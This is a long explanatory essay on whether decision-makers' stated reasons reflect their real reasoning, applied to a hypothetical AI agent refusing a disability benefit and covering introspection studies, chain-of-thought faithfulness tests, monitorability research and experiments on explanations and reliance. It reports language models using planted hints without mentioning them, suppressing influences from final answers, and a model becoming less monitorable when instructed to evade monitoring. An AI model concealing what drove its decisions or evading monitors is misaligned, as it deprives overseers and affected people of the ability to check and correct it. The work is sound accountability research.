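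No study described here has tested a system like this on officials who decide people's claims. Most of the laboratory experiments used students and lasted an hour or two. The field studies mainly measured theft, where the right conduct was clear. To find out whether review improves judgement, a department could introduce it in randomly chosen offices, then have independent panels decide a sample of claims from every office without knowing which offices had been under review. The trial should run for several years, because the forecasters' results changed over ten months and officials may take longer to learn how to satisfy a reviewer.

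Such a trial could also separate parts of accountability that the existing studies combine. Olken's audits came with official examination, a public meeting and some risk of punishment, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Some offices could have reviewers who only ask questions, while others could also have consequences for repeated mistakes. The department could also ask claimants whether they accepted their letters, and check whether those who did had received correct decisions. Accountability might make officials more accurate without helping people like Joan tell a good refusal from a bad one, and none of these experiments measured whether it helps them do that.

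## Whether stated reasons show how a decision was made

When the visiting official asks Keane why he refused a claim she would have awarded, he will have an answer, because people can explain almost anything they have done. His answer helps her correct him only if it gives the reasons that led him to refuse. Psychologists have tested whether people's explanations match their actual reasons since the 1970s, and computer scientists now test language models in much the same way.

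### What people say about their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

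In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers later asked them to name a detergent, expecting the pair to bring the brand Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that the words had probably had an effect. These reports were unreliable too, because for some answers far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced, and for others nobody reported one.

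People also named influences that had made no difference. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Those who hadn't read it predicted a similar increase.

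Partly because of that last result, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own choices by applying ordinary beliefs about what usually causes such choices, rather than by observing what caused them. An outsider with the same beliefs would give the same explanation. On this view, people are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

If this is correct and Keane refused Joan because of the sixty-metre walk, his letter will be accurate. But a colleague who saw only her file and the word "refused" would probably have guessed the same reason, so Joan learns little from the letter about how Keane decided. If he was harsher than usual because hers was the fortieth file of the day, he might not know it, and would still write about the walk.

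Nisbett and Wilson's experiments don't measure how often people are wrong about their reasons because, as they admitted, they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Even so, they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. Critics who reanalysed a related study found clear evidence that participants had some access to those processes.

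*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, argues that sceptical readings of the study fail to identify what introspection could properly tell us about. For example, a shopper who says she chose a pair for its finer knit may be accurately reporting what she noticed. If she is mistaken, it is about why that pair looked finer to her. Similarly, Keane could honestly report what he was thinking when he refused Joan without knowing anything about what had led him to think it.

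### Choice blindness, and when people report better

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether people would explain a choice they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. One man said he liked the earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

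Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, then compared the explanations people gave for real choices with those they gave for switched ones, and found very few differences. So the visiting official can't assume she would recognise an invented reason by how it sounds, since the people who invented such reasons seem not to have recognised them either.

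People choose between two strangers' faces quickly, and few have reason to remember the choice, so we should expect a more accurate account from Keane of his decision on a file he studied for an hour. His accuracy also depends on how and when somebody asks him. Defenders of verbal reports point out that people can often describe what they are attending to while they work on a problem. They do worse when somebody asks them afterwards for a general reason, because they have to fill in what they have forgotten or never noticed.

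Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some of the choices, an expert interviewer helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help, people detected 80% of the switches. However, noticing a switch shows only that a person remembers which face she chose, and she may still not know what made her prefer it.

The department could apply this by having Keane record his thoughts on a few files as he reads them, instead of asking him for reasons months later. He might mention the stick when he comes to it but forget it by the time he writes the letter. A recording would miss influences he never noticed, such as tiredness, and making it might change how he thinks.

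### How to test a reasoning trace

A language model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is more like this kind of recording than like Keane's letter, because the model writes it while working out its answer. But the model can use something in the prompt without mentioning it in the trace.

To test whether a model's stated reasons show how it reached an answer, researchers usually plant a hint. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they treat the hint as having influenced it and check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces mention the hint.

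Suppose an examiner tests the department's agent on 1,000 files where it awarded the benefit. She adds the line "A senior official thinks this claim should fail" to each file and runs the agent again. It refuses 240 of the claims. The official's opinion appears in the trace in 96 of those cases, so the faithfulness rate is 96/240, or 40%.

Some of the 240 may have changed by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The examiner reruns the original files without the extra line and finds that 40 awards become refusals anyway, so the line caused only about 200 of the changes. If all 96 mentions came from those 200, the rate is 48%.

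In the other 760 files, the agent ignored the official. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer in 67–76% of cases despite a misleading cue. Earlier researchers had counted such cases as faithful, but many of the traces in these cases, too, failed to mention the cue. A trace can reasonably leave out a line that made no difference, but if traces also leave out lines that influenced the decision, a tribunal member who reads a single trace can't tell whether an omitted line mattered.

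The test can also detect only the influences that somebody thought to plant. A model that always mentions an official's opinion could still be influenced by the claimant's surname without mentioning it.

### What the tests have found

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who worked with models that developers had not yet trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin's team planted features such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the right answers. These features affected the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written explanations, much as the shoppers did not mention the position of the stockings.

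In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of candour.

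Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers that he could score. He had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace depended on the hint. A second method accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The table gives some of the results.

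| Model | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young's possible explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that the model had changed since the earlier test, and that his judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledging a hint. The choice of judge can also change the order of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of 12 by the first method and first by the second, perhaps because its traces often mention a hint without clearly relying on it. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

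The share of influential hints acknowledged in the traces also varied by type. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% for those citing a professor, and 35.5% for those stating that the model had chosen the same answer before. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

Young also searched for keywords in the traces and the final answers separately. On average, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it in what they present to the user. But the models were instructed to select one option, so the answers may have left out the hint because they were short.

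The gap matters to Joan whatever its cause, because the agent's letter to her is a final answer. A tribunal that wants to know why the agent refused her should ask for the trace as well as the letter.

These tests use artificial hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

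### Incomplete traces can still be informative

Researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that these studies set the wrong standard. They prefer to think of the trace as a scratchpad instead of an account of the model's reasoning. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it, but if it has to work the hint out in several steps, it needs the scratchpad, and the steps should appear there.

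To test this, they collected difficult mathematics problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, then gave it clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others hid it in a puzzle or a calculation. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue, because the answers were whole numbers that it was unlikely to guess.

METR counted a trace as faithful in a relaxed sense if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2". A model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 to 16 and answer 23. Its account of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can follow how it reached 23.

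METR found only three traces that were plausibly unfaithful in this sense among the 21,272 in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out its reasoning. The models did not reliably pass the stricter test of mentioning the clue in the trace, even when the clues were complex. METR also found that the three clues it copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that the models needed no trace to understand them, which helps explain the low rates in those tests.

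The researchers then had another model read the traces, without seeing the clues, and decide whether each solution was genuine. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and correctly judged 96.2% of the others genuine. It caught about 99% even when the clues were simple and many of the traces were unfaithful. A trace can apparently leave out the clue and still show that one was used, for example by giving the answer without any working that leads to it.

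A larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong where the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10,000 decisions use a forbidden source. The detector would catch 99 of them, but it would also flag 376 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. It could still save a tribunal work by leaving it 475 decisions to examine instead of 10,000. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues consistently, and it acknowledged that this might have made them mention the clues more often.

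The argument applies less well to Joan's claim than to a mathematics problem, because a model can go from "walked sixty metres" to "refuse" in one step, without a scratchpad. We should expect the trace to show more of how the decision was made when a claim depends on several years of medical records that the agent has to put in order.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere described being able to read models' reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers could lose this opportunity by changing how they reward models in training, or by building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. It proposes tracking whether people can follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning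 contains what they would need to reach the answer themselves.

OpenAI has built a larger set of tests, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning traces can therefore fail to show what a model is doing. The evidence for the decline came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI said that keeping traces monitorable remained a core goal, and that developers also need ways to audit models without relying on traces.

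### Reading a model's internal representations

Researchers can also look for the model's reasoning in the numbers it computes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token it could write next. In the middle layers, the list means nothing to a human reader.

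The lens translates these middle lists by asking what a small change to one of them would do to the lists after the last layer, at the same point in the text and later on. Write h for the list at a given middle layer. The researchers measured the effect of changing h in a thousand texts and averaged the results:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They averaged because they wanted to know what a list disposes the model to say in general, which may differ from what it leads the model to say in one text. To read a particular list, they multiply it by J, rescale it and apply the model's own table:

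scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The softmax function turns the results into proportions that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this list would generally make the model more likely to say, now or later.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it counted to five. The lens also showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In a model inclined to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers also suppressed the representations that the lens identifies. The model still wrote fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning when it had to reason without writing out the steps. This suggests that the representations contribute to the reasoning.

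Suppose the agent's trace mentions only Joan's walk, but the lens shows "quota" while the agent reads her file. The tribunal would then have a lead. An examiner could remove the department's spending target from the agent's instructions, run the file again and check whether the agent still refuses.

But a list of words is much less than a reason. "Walk", "stick" and "refuse" don't show how much the stick counted. The basic lens finds only concepts that a single token can express, so it would miss "could not repeat the walk". Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are also mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely.

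The lens detects what the model is ready to put into words, but most of the model's processing lies outside that. The position of the stockings affected people who were not ready to mention it even when asked. The lens may miss any similar influences on a model, so a clean reading would not prove that Joan's postcode had played no part. A tribunal would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which it would have to get from the developer unless the model was open.

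### Decisions that a solver derives

A department would not have to discover the agent's reasons if it used a system that can decide only by applying recorded ones. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes one such system, VERDICT, which decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical conditions, and marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then derives the decision.

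We can adapt this to the benefit case. Let w mean that Joan can walk fifty metres, and r that she can do it again the same day. She qualifies unless both are true:

not (w and r)

The language model finds the sixty-metre walk in the physiotherapist's report and records w as true. Suppose it decides that the report doesn't settle r, and the department's policy is to assume that people can repeat a walk unless there is evidence otherwise. It then records r as true and notes that this is an assumption. The solver finds that the requirement cannot hold when w and r are both true, so it refuses the claim.

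To find what would reverse the decision, a second solver keeps the requirement fixed and changes as few of the recorded values as possible. Here, changing either w or r is enough. VERDICT's procedure returns only one smallest set of changes, so the department would also need to ask for the alternatives. The letter could then tell Joan that the department refused her because she walked sixty metres and because it assumed she could do so again. Keane's letter never mentioned that assumption, which Joan could dispute by pointing to her three days in bed.

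VERDICT's designers compared it with systems in which a language model makes the whole decision. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, VERDICT agreed with the reference answers on 90.2% of 552 pairs of patients and trials, compared with 87.9% for the best alternative. The designers also tested whether the alternatives' decisions depended on their stated reasons. When a system rejected a patient, they edited the patient's record to remove the obstacles the system had named, then ran the system again. The systems reversed their decisions in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. One system's prompt asked for all the changes that would make the patient eligible, but even that system reversed its decision in only 57.7% of cases.

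Language models had made the edits, and a clinician who checked a sample found only about 80% of them valid. Even if all the faulty edits were among those that left the decision unchanged, the range would rise only to about 33–81%. Changing the conditions that VERDICT identifies as decisive always reverses the decision, because its solver derives the decision from them.

But this guarantee covers only what happens after the translation. If the language model overlooks the line about Joan lying down, the solver will reason correctly from incomplete facts to the wrong decision, and the record will accurately show those steps. In a second set of 363 pairs, VERDICT disagreed with the official answers 59 times. About half of the disagreements came from how it filled in missing information, and ten came from misreading the text. The patient records were synthetic and tidier than real ones, and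 the trial's evidence that VERDICT's explanations are more useful comes from 32 comparisons by a clinician.

Someone also has to decide whether "had to lie down" means that Joan could not repeat the walk. VERDICT leaves this to the language model, and nobody can derive the model's reading of the phrase from the rules. The record at least shows where the model made that judgement, so Joan can dispute it. A department might try to avoid such disputes by using only conditions that are easy to translate, but that would bring back Nguyen's worry about crude measures.

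### What unfaithful reasons are still good for

Joan can use the reasons in her letter as evidence about the decision, as a commitment, and as something to contest. Unfaithful reasons weaken the first use most. On the earlier figures, claimants could spot a mistake in the explanation for 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones, so if Joan found no mistake, there was a 94% chance that her refusal was right. Suppose instead that the department gives plausible reasons regardless of what produced the refusals, and claimants spot a mistake in only 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 400 refusals, 279 right ones and 63 wrong ones would then seem sound. Only 82% of the refusals that seem sound would be right, which is below Joan's 90% threshold, so she should appeal even if she finds no mistake. She could rely on a letter that seems sound only if claimants could spot a mistake in about two thirds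 of the wrong refusals.

A stated reason can serve as a commitment even if it did not drive the decision. Once Keane has written that a walk counts only if the claimant could repeat it, Joan's adviser can hold him to that rule, whether or not it was why he made the award to Doyle. But if something else drives his decisions, the rule is a poor guide to what he will do next, and somebody has to keep comparing his files to check that he follows it. Language models can also depart from a stated rule. When VERDICT's designers gave the other systems an explicit policy on missing information and applied it to each condition for them, their final decisions still followed it only 71–81% of the time.

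Joan can also contest a bad reason without knowing whether it was the real one. If she shows that the walk proves nothing, the tribunal can overturn a refusal that has no other support. But if the tribunal sends her claim back to the same agent, the agent may refuse her again and give a new reason. The systems that kept rejecting patients after the obstacles were gone suggest that this could happen often, so the tribunal should decide the claim itself.

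If an agent refuses an applicant because of her postcode, the reasons it gives may never point to that, so somebody would still have to test it on files with the postcode changed.

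## Whether explanations help people trust the right decisions

Even if the agent's letter gives its real reasons and the department can prove it, Joan still has to decide whether to accept the refusal. The letter helps her only if it makes her more likely to accept a correct refusal than a wrong one, but it might make every refusal more convincing. Researchers have run many experiments on this, mostly with people who receive a computer's advice and then make the final decision themselves.

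### Trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

Suppose the department turns the agent into an adviser that recommends an award or a refusal, and officials with plenty of time decide. The agent is right in 80 of every 100 cases. The officials see only its recommendations for one month, then see its explanations too for another.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that officials follow (out of 80) | 70 | 78 |
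| Wrong recommendations that officials follow (out of 20) | 14 | 19 |
| Correct final decisions (out of 100) | 76 | 79 |

Explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 76 to 79 out of 100, but officials almost stop distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones. Without explanations, they correctly follow 70 recommendations and correctly reject 6. With explanations, they correctly follow 78 and correctly reject 1. The share of right recommendations they follow rises from 87.5% to 97.5%, while the share of wrong ones they follow rises from 70% to 95%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the explanations had worked, although officials would score 80 if they followed every recommendation without opening a file.

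Accuracy rose only because the agent is usually right. Let a be the share of cases it gets right, and suppose that officials go on following right and wrong recommendations at the same rates. Explanations then improve their decisions when

0.975a + 0.05(1 − a) > 0.875a + 0.3(1 − a)

which means when a is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the agent were right only half the time, the same explanations would lower the officials' score from about 59 to about 51.

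An experiment can therefore measure how much people say they trust the system, how many correct decisions they make, or whether they rely on it appropriately, following it when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. What people say about their trust only roughly predicts what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the system followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

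Researchers measure appropriate reliance in several ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes one that compares people's first answer, the system's advice and their final answer. The comparison separates people who gave up a wrong answer for good advice from people who kept a right answer despite bad advice. The review found limited research on whether the measures are valid in different fields.

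*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by results. Suppose two people with identical finances apply for loans, and the system recommends lending to both. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by results, a banker who followed both recommendations relied on the system appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second, although she could not have distinguished between the applicants. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the system because she can expect it to do better than she would. That is the fairer way to judge one official's decision, but results over many cases still show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

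### What the early experiments found

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the computer in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the computer's help, but the computer alone scored 87%. In another, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted house prices with an average error of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model's own average error was $200,000. In the same study, people who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

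Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes, using questions that people and the computer answered about equally well. Paid online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The comparison group saw the computer's recommendation and its confidence level. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

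On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and the computer 84%. People who saw the computer's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw the words behind the recommendation reached 88%, which is not a reliable difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The averages concealed two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the computer was right. When it was wrong, the explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the computer's mistakes there. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the computer was unsure. People followed the computer's recommendations less in those cases, but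 their overall accuracy did not improve significantly; doubting a recommendation helps only if a person can then find the right answer.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two working together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were mainly in decision tasks. Adding explanations made no reliable difference to how well the combination did.

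### What newer experiments add

Later work mostly confirms this. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which reports an experiment on parole decisions, notes that people working with AI still tend to do worse than the AI alone.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a result similar to the invented example. Explanations increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on whether the system gave one combined recommendation or split up its advice. But the improvement came from cases where the advice was right, which people followed 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct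 advice from incorrect.

People may also miss mistakes in plain view. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers put flaws into a model's written reasoning. People who agreed with the model's verdict and trusted it more were less likely to find the flaws. Some of this is unsurprising, since finding a flaw is a good reason to trust the model less. But many people who missed a flaw still reported high trust. Participants rarely noticed missing steps, possibly because readers fill in gaps in an argument without realising it. Keane's letter had a gap of this kind, because it assumed without saying so that Joan could repeat the walk.

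Whether explanations improve decisions also depends on the kind of task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model helped people more than any other form of support on verbal logic problems. On visual problems, most of the improvement came from seeing the computer's prediction, and no type of additional support was significantly better than another.

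### When people know something the machine doesn't

An official who telephones Joan might learn about her three days in bed, which aren't in the agent's file. He should then give the agent's recommendation less weight. Chen, Gao and Liang tested whether people make this adjustment when they can read the machine's reasoning (*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 2025).

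In one study, 752 people acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A partly random formula that gave personality the most weight determined who was really hired. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they decided alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. They had only the education and experience scores for the first 20 candidates. Before the next 20, they received the personality scores and learned that the AI did not have them. Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

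The recommendations came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one short paragraph and a third saw three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, before people had the personality scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, after they had them | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having them (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

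Everyone made better decisions and departed from the AI more often when they had the personality scores, which the AI lacked. But people who had read the AI's reasoning departed from the AI less often and gained less from the scores, even though they had already made their own decision and knew what the AI was missing. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than a single paragraph.

The smaller gain alone does not prove that the reasoning made people's later decisions worse. Reading it had already made them slightly more accurate in the first 20 cases, when the AI had as much information as they did, so they had less room to improve. The agreement figures are better evidence that people trusted the AI too much, because the researchers designed the task so that people with the personality scores would be more accurate than the AI.

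The "reasoning" was also a tidied version of what Gemini had written. For the extensive version, the researchers told a model to give three reasons for the final decision, in the first person, as if it were still working the answer out. This could easily have removed any doubts in the original. The results therefore apply more to polished summaries, which many AI products display, than to raw reasoning traces. Participants also received no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn from experience when to overrule the AI. Experienced officials might be better at resisting the AI's reasoning, or might find it more convincing because it used the language of their profession.

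### An unfavourable court ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives their average answers on seven-point scales.

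| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

People who read an explanation felt that the court had taken their need to understand seriously. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to this feeling of respect, which accounted for 61–72% of the statistical link between explanations and trust.

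The psychologist Tom Tyler studied procedural justice, or whether people think an authority has used a fair process. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts. Those who thought they had been treated fairly were more likely to consider the authorities legitimate, whether or not they got the result they wanted. Tyler emphasised three parts of fair treatment, which were a chance to be heard, a neutral decision-maker and respect.

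Two experiments qualify this. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, and that a hearing and more understandable decisions narrow the gap. But people seemed to consider human judges fairer largely because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. People apparently value a fair process partly because they expect it to get the answer right. In an experiment that the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer helped to run, 929 people judged AI systems that allocated resources. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether they trusted the system and thought it fair. Everyone in the Dublin study lost, so it could not compare the effect of an explanation with the effect of winning.

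The press release presents the lower intention to appeal as a benefit, but that depends on who stops appealing. Suppose 100 people lose their cases, 20 of the rulings are wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds. Without an explanation, 60% of the losers appeal. A reassuring explanation lowers the rate to 45% for right and wrong rulings alike. If the losers can check the explanation, 25% of those with right rulings appeal, as do 80% of those with wrong ones.

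| | Hopeless appeals | Wrong rulings that stand | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 8 | 60 |
| Reassuring explanation | 36 | 11 | 45 |
| Explanation that losers can check | 20 | 4 | 36 |

Using the values from Joan's decision, avoiding a hopeless appeal gains 10 and leaving a mistake uncorrected loses 90. The reassuring explanation prevents 12 hopeless appeals, a gain of 120, but leaves three more mistakes uncorrected, a loss of 270, so the net loss is 150. If an explanation makes people equally less likely to appeal right and wrong rulings, it is a gain only when fewer than one ruling in ten is wrong. The court couldn't tell from the number of appeals whether its explanations were merely reassuring, because appeals also fall when explanations help people judge the rulings correctly.

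In the Dublin figures, which do not separate right rulings from wrong ones, a general description of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and an explanation of the particular recommendation reduced it by 0.93. The general description had about 86% of the effect of the specific explanation but gave people almost nothing with which to check their own ruling, so most of the reduction probably came from reassurance.

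Feeling respected may still matter, especially if courts owe people reasons anyway. But a court that claims to respect people should also make sure its explanations don't discourage justified appeals. These participants had nothing at stake, and we know little about people who do. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes there affected the people whose cases went through them.

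### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. In their main example, a person must decide whether a maze has a way through, and the AI's answer is yes. Without an explanation, the person must trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws a route, the person can trace it in seconds, accept the answer if the route is clear, and solve only the mazes where the route crosses a wall.

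Even a poor adviser is useful if people can check its answers. Suppose someone can identify 80% of a set of images alone. The AI identifies only 10%, but its explanations always allow her to tell when it is right. If she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, her expected accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

or 82%, which is better than either could do alone.

Whether an explanation lets people check an answer depends on the question as well as the explanation. A clear route drawn through a maze proves that the maze can be solved, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it can't. A route to one exit doesn't show which of three exits is nearest, but the shortest routes to all three would. A highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia can establish where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise in a film review can't establish that the critic liked the film, because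 the review may end by calling it terrible. The explanation doesn't have to show how the AI reached its answer, since people can check that a route is clear however the AI found it.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but it was unclear whether the explanations had helped.

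The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the cases after the results were known, and some of their classifications are debatable. They decided that the written arguments in Bansal's logic questions did not allow verification. But a careful reader can often check a logical argument, and the 2026 experiment found that explanations helped most on logic problems in words. One difference is that Bansal's team wrote a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. An argument written to make a wrong answer sound right is hard to check in a minute. *Critical or Compliant?* suggests the same difficulty, because its participants were shown the flawed steps and still missed many of them. Even when an explanation can be checked in principle, a reader needs the time, knowledge and inclination to check it.

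Another problem in the hiring experiment was that participants could confirm one of the AI's reasons for rejecting a candidate without knowing whether the recommendation was right. The reason was that an earlier candidate, with better education and the same experience, had not been hired. Participants could check this against the ten past decisions, but hiring also depended on personality.

People who look at the evidence seem to be more cautious. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. The evidence may have made people more careful, or careful people may have been more likely to look at it.

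Joan's refusal is harder to check than the maze but easier than the film review. She can check better than anyone in the department whether she walked sixty metres and whether she could have done it again. She can't easily check how much the rules allow a single walk to count. Fok and Weld draw on research which found that groups accept a correct answer more readily when members share a system for judging answers, have enough information, and can recognise the solution once somebody presents it. A letter that listed each condition and assumption, as VERDICT's records do, could bring Joan closer to meeting those requirements, especially if it gave the evidence on both sides. She might then notice that the three days in bed are missing. An official who advises on the file could see the same list before the recommendation.

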